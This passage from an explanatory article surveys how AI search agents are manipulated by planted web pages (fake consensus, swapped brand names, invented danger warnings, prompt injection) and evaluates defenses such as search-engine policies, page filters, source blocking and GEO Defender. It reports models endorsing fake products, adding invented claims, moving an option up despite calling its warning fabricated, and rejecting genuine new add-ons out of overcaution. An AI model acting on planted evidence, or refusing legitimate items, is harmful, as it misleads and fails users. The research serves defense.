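A page in the results may also go unread. *Lazy Grounding* (2026) describes a test in which planted results appeared in all 100 runs of two search agents. Tongyi Deep Research opened at least one planted document in 74 runs, while Gemini 3 Flash did so in only two, though it could still see the snippets. On the questions the study uses to compare the two agents, the planted material lowered Tongyi's accuracy by 17.3 percentage points and Gemini's by 3.3.

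Follow-up searches can also reduce the influence of a false page. *Security of Deep Research Agents* (2026), a survey of the field, reports that one planted page often loses its influence when an agent checks other sources, but that coordinated evidence that appears across repeated searches is much more effective. In SearchGEO, follow-up searches on new subjects returned only clean results, which gave the models a chance to recover, but not all of them benefited. DeepSeek-V4-Pro searched 4.9 times per question and still endorsed more invented products than Claude Sonnet 4.6, which searched 2.3 times.

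Another difficulty is that GPT-5.4-mini drafted the false pages, took the test as one of the 13 models and judged all the answers, including its own. Claude Opus 4.7 rejudged a sample of GPT-5.4-mini's answers and agreed with the original judgment on all of them. This check is limited because GPT-5.4-mini endorsed only two invented products in the whole main test, so the sample could have included very few endorsements. It also did not cover the other 12 models' answers.

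Two further checks are more convincing. The judge reported only one endorsement among 572 answers from clean search results, and the researchers found that it was a mistake. They also had Claude Opus 4.7 rewrite a sample of the false pages and tested GPT-5.4-mini again, and at most one of its 308 results changed. Errors this rare could not produce the gap between 0% and 31.4%.

### A test that reverses the order

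Luo and Chen (2026), in *One Polluted Page Is Enough*, found almost the opposite of the earlier pattern, in which Claude Sonnet 4.6 seemed safe and Gemini 3 Flash did not. They saved ten search results, mostly in Chinese, for each of 225 products, from phones to restaurants. In the top three results, they replaced the name of the leading real brand with an invented one and changed nothing else. Then they gave the ten pages to 12 models and asked for recommendations.

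Four models took part in both studies. In the conditions compared here, false content occupied three of the ten results.

| Model | False consensus, Chen and colleagues | Replaced brand names, Luo and Chen |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0% | 49.8% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 9.1% | 51.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 52.3% | 40.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 72.7% | 13.3% |

Luo and Chen counted an answer as a success if it named the invented brand. Their looser definition does not explain the reversal, because 99% of those answers included the brand in their list of recommendations.

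The altered pages probably explain the difference between the two tests. The false pages in SearchGEO promoted a product, and Claude often detected signs of coordination. In the other test, the text came from real web pages about a real product, so there was no sales pitch to detect. The models also could not search again to check whether the brand existed. Many questions were about taste, where a model has little information to check the pages against. Claude Sonnet 4.6 recommended the invented name in all 15 restaurant questions, but in only three of 15 questions about phones and computers.

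Models tended to resist invented brands better when they knew the real ones. The researchers asked six of the models for recommendations without search results and measured how much their lists overlapped. Invented brands did worse in categories where the models agreed more on the real brands, with a correlation of −0.65 across 15 categories. On average, the models fell for the invented name in 81.7% of questions about restaurants and 22.8% of those about phones and computers. This fits the add-on test, in which GPT-5.4-mini did worst on software it was very unlikely to know.

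The number of false pages mattered here too. A single altered page fooled the two most vulnerable models in 27% of cases when it was the first result. Further down the list, it fooled the six open models in only 1% to 4% of cases. With three altered pages, the two most vulnerable models recommended the invented brand in over 73% of answers. In SearchGEO, by contrast, moving the three false pages down the results had no statistically significant effect on Gemini 3 Flash.

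Larger models were not reliably safer. In SearchGEO, the bigger or more expensive model in a family usually resisted manipulation better, and Chen and colleagues warn that safety could come to depend on price. But in Luo and Chen's tests, Gemini 3.1 Pro recommended invented brands three times as often as the cheaper Gemini 3 Flash.

More reasoning did not reliably help either. When the researchers switched off step-by-step reasoning in two small models, the rates fell by 18 and 9 percentage points. But when models noticed the invented brand and rejected it, their reasoning was about six times as long as when they accepted it. A short period of reasoning seems to lead a model to use the false evidence without examining it long enough to find the flaw. Some answers also strengthened the case with claims that none of the altered pages had made. For example, Claude Opus 4.7 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro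 described an invented brand of screen protector as popular in online communities.

### Caution as a weakness

Web content can manipulate a model by exploiting its tendency to protect the user. In *Welcome to the Age of Agent Ads*, Davidson, Šakota and colleagues (2026) had eight commercial models rank seven beauty products, supplements, job offers or rental homes. One of the seven was described as free of something the researchers had invented, a true but meaningless claim. A fabricated search result then presented the invented thing as dangerous. A cautious model might rank the "safe" option higher and the other six lower.

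Gemini 3.1 Pro and both Claude models in the study, including Opus 4.8, did so in most of the four categories. GPT-5.4 and the two Grok models mostly did not, and sometimes ranked the option lower than before. The Claude models were also among the most likely to search for the unfamiliar term, which is how they would come across the false warning.

When Davidson and colleagues asked the models directly, most identified the invented terms and warnings as fake almost every time. But while ranking, the models hardly ever said that someone might be manipulating them. Claude Opus 4.8 raised this possibility in at most 10% of its explanations, and in one case it called the warning fabricated and still moved the option up.

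Telling a model to distrust every unfamiliar term would not solve this, because the model would also reject real new products and dangers, much as Claude rejected OpenClaw. When the researchers asked models to separate invented terms from real ones, the models did so almost perfectly for real terms that had existed before 2023, but only somewhat better than guessing for those that had appeared since February 2026.

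Manipulation can work using only true statements. *Language-model agents' beliefs can be manipulated via truthful evidence in open channel* (2026) describes a test in which agents received fragments of evidence that were each true but together suggested an unfounded rumor. All 14 models accepted such rumors, 12 of them at rates above 65%. Checking each retrieved sentence for accuracy would not have detected the manipulation.

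### Newer models

Anthropic and OpenAI have released newer models since these experiments, and their published tests show continued progress against planted instructions. Claude Opus 5, released in July 2026, followed none in 129 browser scenarios, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. In a broader test by the security firm Gray Swan, attackers given 15 tries succeeded in 2.0% of cases against Opus 5, compared with 5.5% against Opus 4.8. OpenAI's three GPT-5.6 models followed between 2.9% and 3.8% of the instructions planted in emails, web pages and other material, as TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* reported in August. The companies' tests differ, so the figures do not show which model is safer.

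They also say little about false evidence. Anthropic's summary of its agent safety tests for Opus 5 lists three subjects: malicious use of the model, influence operations run by the model itself, and prompt injection. Its September summary for Mythos 5.1 lists the same three. A fabricated review or a group of agreeing pages fits none of these subjects, because the user means no harm and the pages contain no instructions for the model.

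Anthropic reports that Claude Sonnet 5, which followed Sonnet 4.6 in June, resists prompt injection better than its predecessor. That improvement may not protect it from planted false claims. Sonnet 4.6 already ignored every hidden instruction in SearchGEO, yet it recommended an invented brand about half the time in a test that contained no instructions.

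## What search companies, platforms and regulators do about it

Training models to ignore planted instructions does little against false evidence, but other defenses can act before the model reads it. Moderators can remove a forum comment, and a search engine can filter out any page as spam or rank it low. The AI search system can then reject the page, exclude certain kinds of sources or warn the model about them. All of these except the warnings reduce the chance that the model sees a false claim, while warnings reduce the chance that it repeats or endorses one it has seen.

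### Moderation on forums and wikis

Moderators and automated systems remove posts that break the rules of platforms such as Reddit. Zhang and colleagues expect a planted comment to last longer where moderation is light. They cite a study of Reddit in which highly organized communities did much more to moderate misinformation themselves, while other communities consistently upvoted low-credibility content.

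Even a platform with many editors can miss false content for years. On Chinese Wikipedia, one person wrote hundreds of fake articles about Russian history that went undiscovered for more than a decade. Editors can at least check historical claims against history books. A planted product recommendation may be harder to expose, because a moderator usually can't establish whether an anonymous user really liked a towing service.

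Moderators may also act too late. A search engine can copy a comment before anyone deletes it, and an AI search system may keep using the copy. Doubao, for example, cited articles four days after Liu and colleagues had deleted them. The supplement forum that changed its rules had noticed the manipulation, but its moderators could not tell how many comments they had missed.

### What Bing and Google forbid

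Since mid-2024, Bing has prohibited website owners from planting instructions for its language models (prompt injection) and warned that offenders could be ranked lower or removed from the results, according to Search Engine Roundtable's *Prompt Injection Added To Bing Webmaster Guidelines* (2024).

In February 2026, Microsoft rewrote Bing's guidelines to cover Copilot's answers as well as search results. It expanded a short rule into a full section on "Prompt Injection and AI Manipulation", Search Engine Journal reports. The rule against keyword stuffing now also covers text designed to trigger citations or AI responses, so it can apply to a page that contains no instructions. The guidelines explicitly accept GEO, which they describe as work that makes content eligible for use in AI answers, so the author's purpose matters, as it does under Google's rules.

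Microsoft relaxed another rule at the same time. The old guidelines called all machine-generated content malicious, while the new ones say that Bing may exclude large-scale content produced without oversight or editorial review.

Microsoft's penalties now extend to AI answers. According to the Bing guidelines quoted in Search Engine Roundtable's *Microsoft Updates Bing Webmaster Guidelines (A Bit)* (2026), an offender may lose visibility in Bing, become less eligible as a source for AI answers or disappear from the index. In principle, Microsoft could therefore leave a page in the ordinary results but stop Copilot from using it. Website owners can also mark parts of a page, such as customer comments on a shop's site, that they don't want in search snippets or AI summaries.

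Ticong reports that Google describes its May 2026 change as a clarification of rules it already enforced. Several older rules closely fit the known cases. Google forbids hidden text, groups of websites meant to disguise mass-produced content, and fake contact details for a real business, which the customer-service scams used. It looks for violations with automated systems and human reviewers, and may lower a site's rank or remove it from the results. Removal also keeps the site out of Google's AI answers.

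Little public evidence shows how well Google enforces these rules against AI manipulation. Search Engine Roundtable's *Google June 2026 Spam Update Has Finished Rolling Out* (2026) reports that Google ran a spam update from 24 to 26 June and described it only as "a normal spam update". Google's *August 2026 spam update* (2026) records another from 18 to 21 August. These dates don't show how many manipulated AI answers the updates prevented.

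Google's enforcement may have affected some websites before the May clarification. In March, search consultants described sites that had lost rank after publishing self-promotional lists, and Lily Ray had found about 30 such sites, according to Search Engine Roundtable's *Is Google Hitting Self-Promotional Listicles Hard Again?* (2026). Google later warned against such lists, according to Search Engine Roundtable's review of April and May (2026). The ranking losses fit Google's statement that it was already enforcing the rules. But the consultants were collecting cases that matched their suspicion, and Google also released a spam update and a broader ranking update in March, either of which could have lowered a site's rank for other reasons.

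In October, after the clarification, journalists were still reporting fake support numbers in Google's results. Researchers who queried Google's AI search that month found articles from the Chinese promotional network among its sources.

### Borrowed reputation and European law

A seller can also publish on a site that search engines already rank highly. This matters for AI answers because Gemini relied heavily on an established site in the tests by Guerra and colleagues. Since 2024, Google has prohibited third-party content published on a site mainly to benefit from that site's ranking. The policy does not treat forums, comment sections or press release services as violations in themselves, but separate rules cover spam that users post there.

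After discussions with the European Commission, Google changed how it enforces its site reputation policy in the European Economic Area (the EU, Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway). The change took effect on 30 August 2026, according to Google's *Update to the Site Reputation Policy* (2026). One of Google's examples of a violation is an educational site that hosts sponsored reviews of payday loans. Google may penalize those pages for users outside the area, but for users inside it, Google may treat them as separate from the rest of the site, so that they compete with other payday loan pages on their own merits. Google also lifted its earlier penalties under this policy for European users, and European site owners can take some disputes to mediation.

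Google warns that applying the Digital Markets Act too broadly could prevent it from dealing with real threats to search results. This EU law regulates the largest technology platforms, including Google, so the company has its own reasons to want a narrow reading. The European approach also aims to remove the advantage that a section borrows from its main site, but more slowly, because a separated section does not immediately lose the main site's ranking signals. Until it does, an AI search system could still find the page more easily than it deserves. The ban on manipulating AI responses also applies inside the area.

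In China, the internet regulator's September bulletin about GEO coincided with the promotional network's move away from ranked lists.

### Old spam and new spam

Search engines have filtered spam for decades, and some of that protection carries over to AI search. *Unveiling the Resilience of LLM-Enhanced Search Engines against Black-Hat SEO Manipulation* (Chen, Hong and colleagues, 2026) measured how much. Black-hat SEO is another name for search spam.

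The researchers searched Google for 11,800 terms, some connected with illegal content and others simply popular, and looked for spam in the top 50 results. They kept 1,000 pairs of a search term and a spam page, 200 for each of five old techniques, such as keyword stuffing, links between worthless sites, and showing search engines a different page from the one visitors see. They then entered each term three times into nine AI search systems, including ChatGPT, Gemini, Perplexity and STORM.

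A spam page could fail because the system did not search, because the search did not return the page or because the answer did not cite it. On average, 15.7% of attempts failed at the start. The search stopped 98.2% of those that remained, and the writing of the answer stopped 85.2% of the rest. The share that succeeded was therefore

(1 − 0.157) × (1 − 0.982) × (1 − 0.852) ≈ 0.0022,

or about one in 450. This is the basis for the study's finding that AI search systems block 99.78% of such attacks. The average hides some differences. ChatGPT never cited a spam page, while the published rates imply that Perplexity did so in about 0.6% of attempts and Komo, a smaller service, in about 1.6%.

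Some of these failures did not happen because the systems blocked spam. ChatGPT ran no search for 75.8% of the terms, and in about seven out of ten of those cases it had mistaken the search term for a statement. The search stage also had an advantage, because a spam page could come from anywhere in Google's top 50, while an AI search system usually reads far fewer results. When the researchers entered the systems' rewritten queries into Google, 98.2% did not bring back the original spam page. An honest page in 40th place could easily disappear in the same way, so these figures partly reflect how much search results vary, not only how well the systems recognize spam. The models were also old, including GPT-4o mini and Gemini 1.5.

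In a second experiment, the researchers tested manipulation designed for AI search. They put up 450 websites promoting invented brands of the same kind of product and asked the systems for recommendations from these sites only. Pages adapted to how the systems rewrite questions and choose passages did best. In several systems, they produced at least twice as many successes as unaltered pages. The old technique that had worked best in the first experiment, mixing legitimate text with illicit promotion, produced almost none.

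The second experiment had no honest competitors and barely tested spam filters, so it shows which changes the systems favor but not how often such pages would succeed on the open web. The models from OpenAI and Google refused to open any of the sites. Still, filters built to catch link farms and keyword stuffing have little to detect in a readable product review, which is the kind of text GEO vendors now sell.

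### Rejecting pages before the model reads them

An AI search system can check search results and withhold suspicious pages from the model. *SearchInject* (Zhou, Jing and colleagues, 2026) describes a filter that gives each page a risk score based on its relevance to the search, signs of spam such as repeated keywords, and how much the text resembles an instruction to a model. The filter rejects pages that score above a threshold and replaces them with lower-ranked pages. The researchers, most of whom work at Google, set the threshold so that the filter rejected no more than 0.5% of clean results in a practice set.

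They tested the filter with 300 queries on a collection of 5,183 scientific abstracts. For each query, they added four pages containing planted instructions, each built in a different way and tested separately. The table shows how often the manipulated page was among the ten results passed to the model.

| Search method | Without the filter | With the filter | Clean results wrongly rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
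| Matching keywords | 94.1% | 15.8% | 0.59% |
| Combination of both methods | 91.6% | 15.1% | 0.62% |
| Matching related terms | 84.5% | 13.8% | 0.65% |

Exposure fell by about 83% to 84% with each method, but the share of clean results wrongly removed was slightly above the 0.5% limit. If these mistakes were spread evenly, a list of ten honest pages would lose one in about every 16 searches. Another page moved up each time, so a standard score of ranking quality, which runs from 0 to 1, fell by at most 0.0018. Zhou and colleagues recommend watching for publishers whose pages the filter repeatedly rejects, because a low average error rate can hide serious harm to a single publisher.

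Combining the signals seems to have limited the loss of quality. A filter that used only signs of spam reduced exposure to 14.4% but lowered the quality score by 0.111. One that checked only for instructions lowered quality by just 0.007 but left exposure at 41.7%. The combined filter reduced exposure to 14.9% and lowered quality by 0.0014. The comparison is rough because the three filters rejected different shares of clean pages.

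The study does not show that the filter prevents manipulated answers. In a follow-up with 104 cases and two small models, the researchers could not confirm that either model had followed a planted instruction even without the filter, so they could not measure whether the filter made such attacks less successful. They also developed and tested the filter on the same four kinds of page, and did not test it on false evidence or against an attacker who could adapt to it.

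### Leaving out user-generated content

AI search systems can also ignore pages that the public can edit. Zhang and colleagues tried this with Co-STORM by blocking eight platforms, including Reddit and Wikipedia. This keeps any comment planted on those platforms out of the system's sources.

| Average per report, 176 questions | All sources | Platforms blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Pages retrieved | 12.5 | 10.2 |
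| Citations | 14.9 | 12.9 |
| Words | 547 | 514 |
| Quality score (1 to 5) | 4.30 | 4.26 |
| Source diversity (0 to 1) | 0.604 | 0.585 |

The agent did not run extra searches to replace the missing pages, so the reports rested on fewer sources. Quality fell by only 0.04 points, but Zhang and colleagues argue that blocking removes real expertise and that their scores are poor at detecting the loss. They suspect that the grades, which a language model gave for coverage, novelty, relevance and depth, mostly reflect how well the writing model puts its material together. The diversity score compares the meaning of the sources and does not fully capture what is distinctive about forum posts, such as personal experience.

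The paper's criticism of the scores is convincing, because a well-written report on canceling a Comcast subscription could get full marks while leaving out the one obstacle that customers complain about. But a weak measurement does not prove a large loss. The abstract's claim that blocking degrades the reports is stronger than a difference of 0.04 can support. A better test would have people use the reports, or include questions whose answers appear only in forums.

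Blocking also misses smaller platforms that are not on the list and ordinary sites that have been hacked. It could hurt other systems much more than it hurt Co-STORM, since many of their most-cited sites accept posts from ordinary users, as Liu and colleagues found.

### Why a fluency filter keeps the wrong text

A system can look for planted text within platforms instead of blocking them entirely. One possible method is a perplexity filter, which removes the least predictable passages to catch gibberish.

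Zhang and colleagues compared 300 forum snippets containing a planted comment with 300 clean snippets of the same length. The planted snippets were more predictable, averaging 3.29 against 3.51 on a scale where lower means more predictable. A model had written the planted comments in smooth, standard prose, while real forum users make typos, use slang and leave sentences unfinished. A filter that removes unpredictable text would therefore tend to discard real people's comments and keep the planted ones.

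Reversing the filter so that it targets fluent text would not help much. Given a random planted snippet and a random clean one, the best of the three methods tested would rate the planted one as more fluent about 67.5% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A reversed filter would also penalize honest people who write well or use a model to correct their grammar.

A language model could read each snippet and judge whether it looks manipulated. Checking only user-generated content would increase the number of model calls the three research agents make by 7% to 11%, and checking every page would increase it by 33% to 61%. Zhang and colleagues calculated these increases but did not measure how many planted comments such a check would catch. A similar check gave only partial protection in the SafeSearch tests. A smaller, specialized detector would take less computing power, but its developers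 would need many labeled examples of planted comments and have to keep up with new techniques. It would also mistakenly remove some honest comments that mention a product.

### Checking whether sources are independent

Chen and colleagues argue that a system should counter false consensus by tracing where information came from, checking whether its sources are independent and following chains of citations back to their origin.

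A search system could group pages that probably share an origin and count each group once. Clues include a common owner, shared passages, and accounts that repeatedly promote the same clients within hours of each other. The researchers who mapped the Chinese network used such clues, but they had hundreds of thousands of articles collected over many months. An AI search system has a few seconds and perhaps ten pages, so it would need a record of suspicious sites and accounts prepared in advance.

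The system does not have to be certain. In the earlier weedkiller example, reviewers praised a good product 80% of the time and a bad one 20% of the time, and three independent favorable reviews gave odds of 64 to 1. Now suppose there is a 50% chance that one reviewer wrote all three. The odds become

(0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.8³) ÷ (0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.2³) = 0.656 ÷ 0.104 ≈ 6.3,

or about 6 to 1, not much better than the 4 to 1 from a single review. A moderate suspicion of a shared origin is enough to remove most of the false confidence.

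An advantage of this approach is that it doesn't depend on detecting bad intentions. Ten news sites that republish one press release may all be acting honestly, but they provide only one piece of evidence. The system can count them once without labeling any of them as manipulative.

In practice, it is hard to know who is behind a page. Zhou and colleagues had no reliable information about ownership or origin for their filter, and they leave its value as an open question. Chen and colleagues also point out that manipulation takes less effort than defense, because a manipulator has to publish only a few easily made pages, while the system has to check its sources for every question.

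### Warnings and guidance for the model

Telling the model to be careful takes far fewer resources. In SearchGEO, Chen and colleagues warned three of the more vulnerable models to examine their sources, compare them with one another and look for planted instructions. They based the warning on guidance from OWASP, an organization that publishes security advice for software developers. They also ran those models inside the personal assistant OpenClaw with nearly its standard settings.

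| Model | No defense | With the warning | Inside OpenClaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 31.4% | 24.6% | 34.1% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 20.1% | 12.9% | 12.9% |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 17.4% | 6.1% | 13.6% |

The warning helped all three models, preventing about two-thirds of MiniMax's endorsements but only about a fifth of Gemini's. Dong and colleagues had found little effect from a warning about unreliable websites, so the wording, the model and the type of manipulation all seem to matter.

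OpenClaw's settings lowered the attacker's success rate for two models and slightly raised it for Gemini. But when a page posed as an authority, the rate for Gemini rose from 27.3% to 59.1%. The researchers did not identify which part of OpenClaw caused this. A company that changes the software around a model would have to repeat its safety tests, even if the model stays the same. It would also have to test for excessive caution, such as Claude's rejection of genuine add-ons.

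In *When Optimization Becomes Manipulation*, Li, Shao and colleagues (2026) used training and more detailed guidance against a different attack, in which someone uses GEO software to rewrite a page so that models will cite it more. The rewrite doesn't change the page's facts or add instructions, so neither a fact-checker nor a detector of planted instructions would catch it.

Their defense, GEO Defender, first changes how the system ranks the pages it has retrieved. The researchers trained the ranker on examples in which it should prefer the original page, or another relevant page, to the rewritten one. They measured how training changed each page's share of the ranker's preference:

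correction = log(new share ÷ old share).

Suppose the ranker originally gave a rewritten page a share of 40% and an honest competitor 20%, and after training gives them 10% and 30%. Each page's correction is the natural logarithm of its new share divided by its old one, which is about −1.39 for the rewritten page and +0.41 for the honest one. Training widens the gap between the corrections for rewritten and honest pages. A further rule encourages similar corrections for honest pages, so their order relative to one another changes little.

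The ranker passes the top five of ten pages to the model that writes the answer. This model also receives written advice on using sources. The advice, which another model compiled by comparing successful and failed defenses, covers signs of manipulation and cases in which a page looks suspicious but is useful.

The researchers built the defense from 36 examples and tested it on 616 others with five models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. They counted an attack as successful if the answer used the rewritten page as a source. They also measured how much the answer used the other pages, compared with an answer written from clean results.

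| Defense | Attack success rate | Use of other pages |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50.3% | 87.8% |
| Perplexity filter | 50.0% | 87.7% |
| Fixed warning | 47.0% | 83.3% |
| GEO Defender | 6.2% | 94.1% |

The perplexity filter had almost no effect. The fixed warning worked best on GPT-5.5, where it lowered the success rate from 45.5% to 36.4%, but the model's use of the other pages also fell, from 89.7% to 71.7%. GEO Defender brought the success rate below 8% for every model, and the average answer-quality score fell by only 0.01. It also worked against four rewriting methods that the researchers had not used to build it.

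Most of the gain may come from the ranking. On GPT-5.5, the new ranker alone cut the success rate to 10.1%, with 98.8% use of other pages. The written advice alone cut the success rate to 10.4%, but use of other pages dropped to 78.0%. With both, the success rate was 5.0% and use of other pages was 86.7%.

The low attack rate has a drawback that the table does not show. If all ten pages were equally good, an unaltered page would be among the top five half the time. The rewritten page is used in only 6.2% of cases, so it has probably been ranked well below where its facts alone would place it. Li and colleagues accept that optimization and manipulation differ only in intent, which the ranker cannot detect. A gardener who uses the same software to improve an honest page about weedkillers could therefore lose most of the page's visibility, and "use of other pages" would not record the loss.

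### Checking the finished answer

A system can also check the answer after the model has written it. Zhang and colleagues tested whether a successful attack makes a report look unusual. For Co-STORM, manipulated reports were closer in meaning to clean reports on the same question (average similarity 0.857) than clean reports on different questions about the same topic were to each other (0.723). The other two agents showed the same pattern.

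The researchers conclude that checks of this kind are ineffective, because a planted product changes only a sentence or two, which the agent writes in its usual style. Their comparison makes the manipulated reports look somewhat more normal than it should, since two reports on the same question naturally resemble each other more than reports on different questions. Comparing two clean reports on the same question would have been a fairer test. In ordinary use, though, detection would be harder than in the study, because the system would have no report it knew to be clean.
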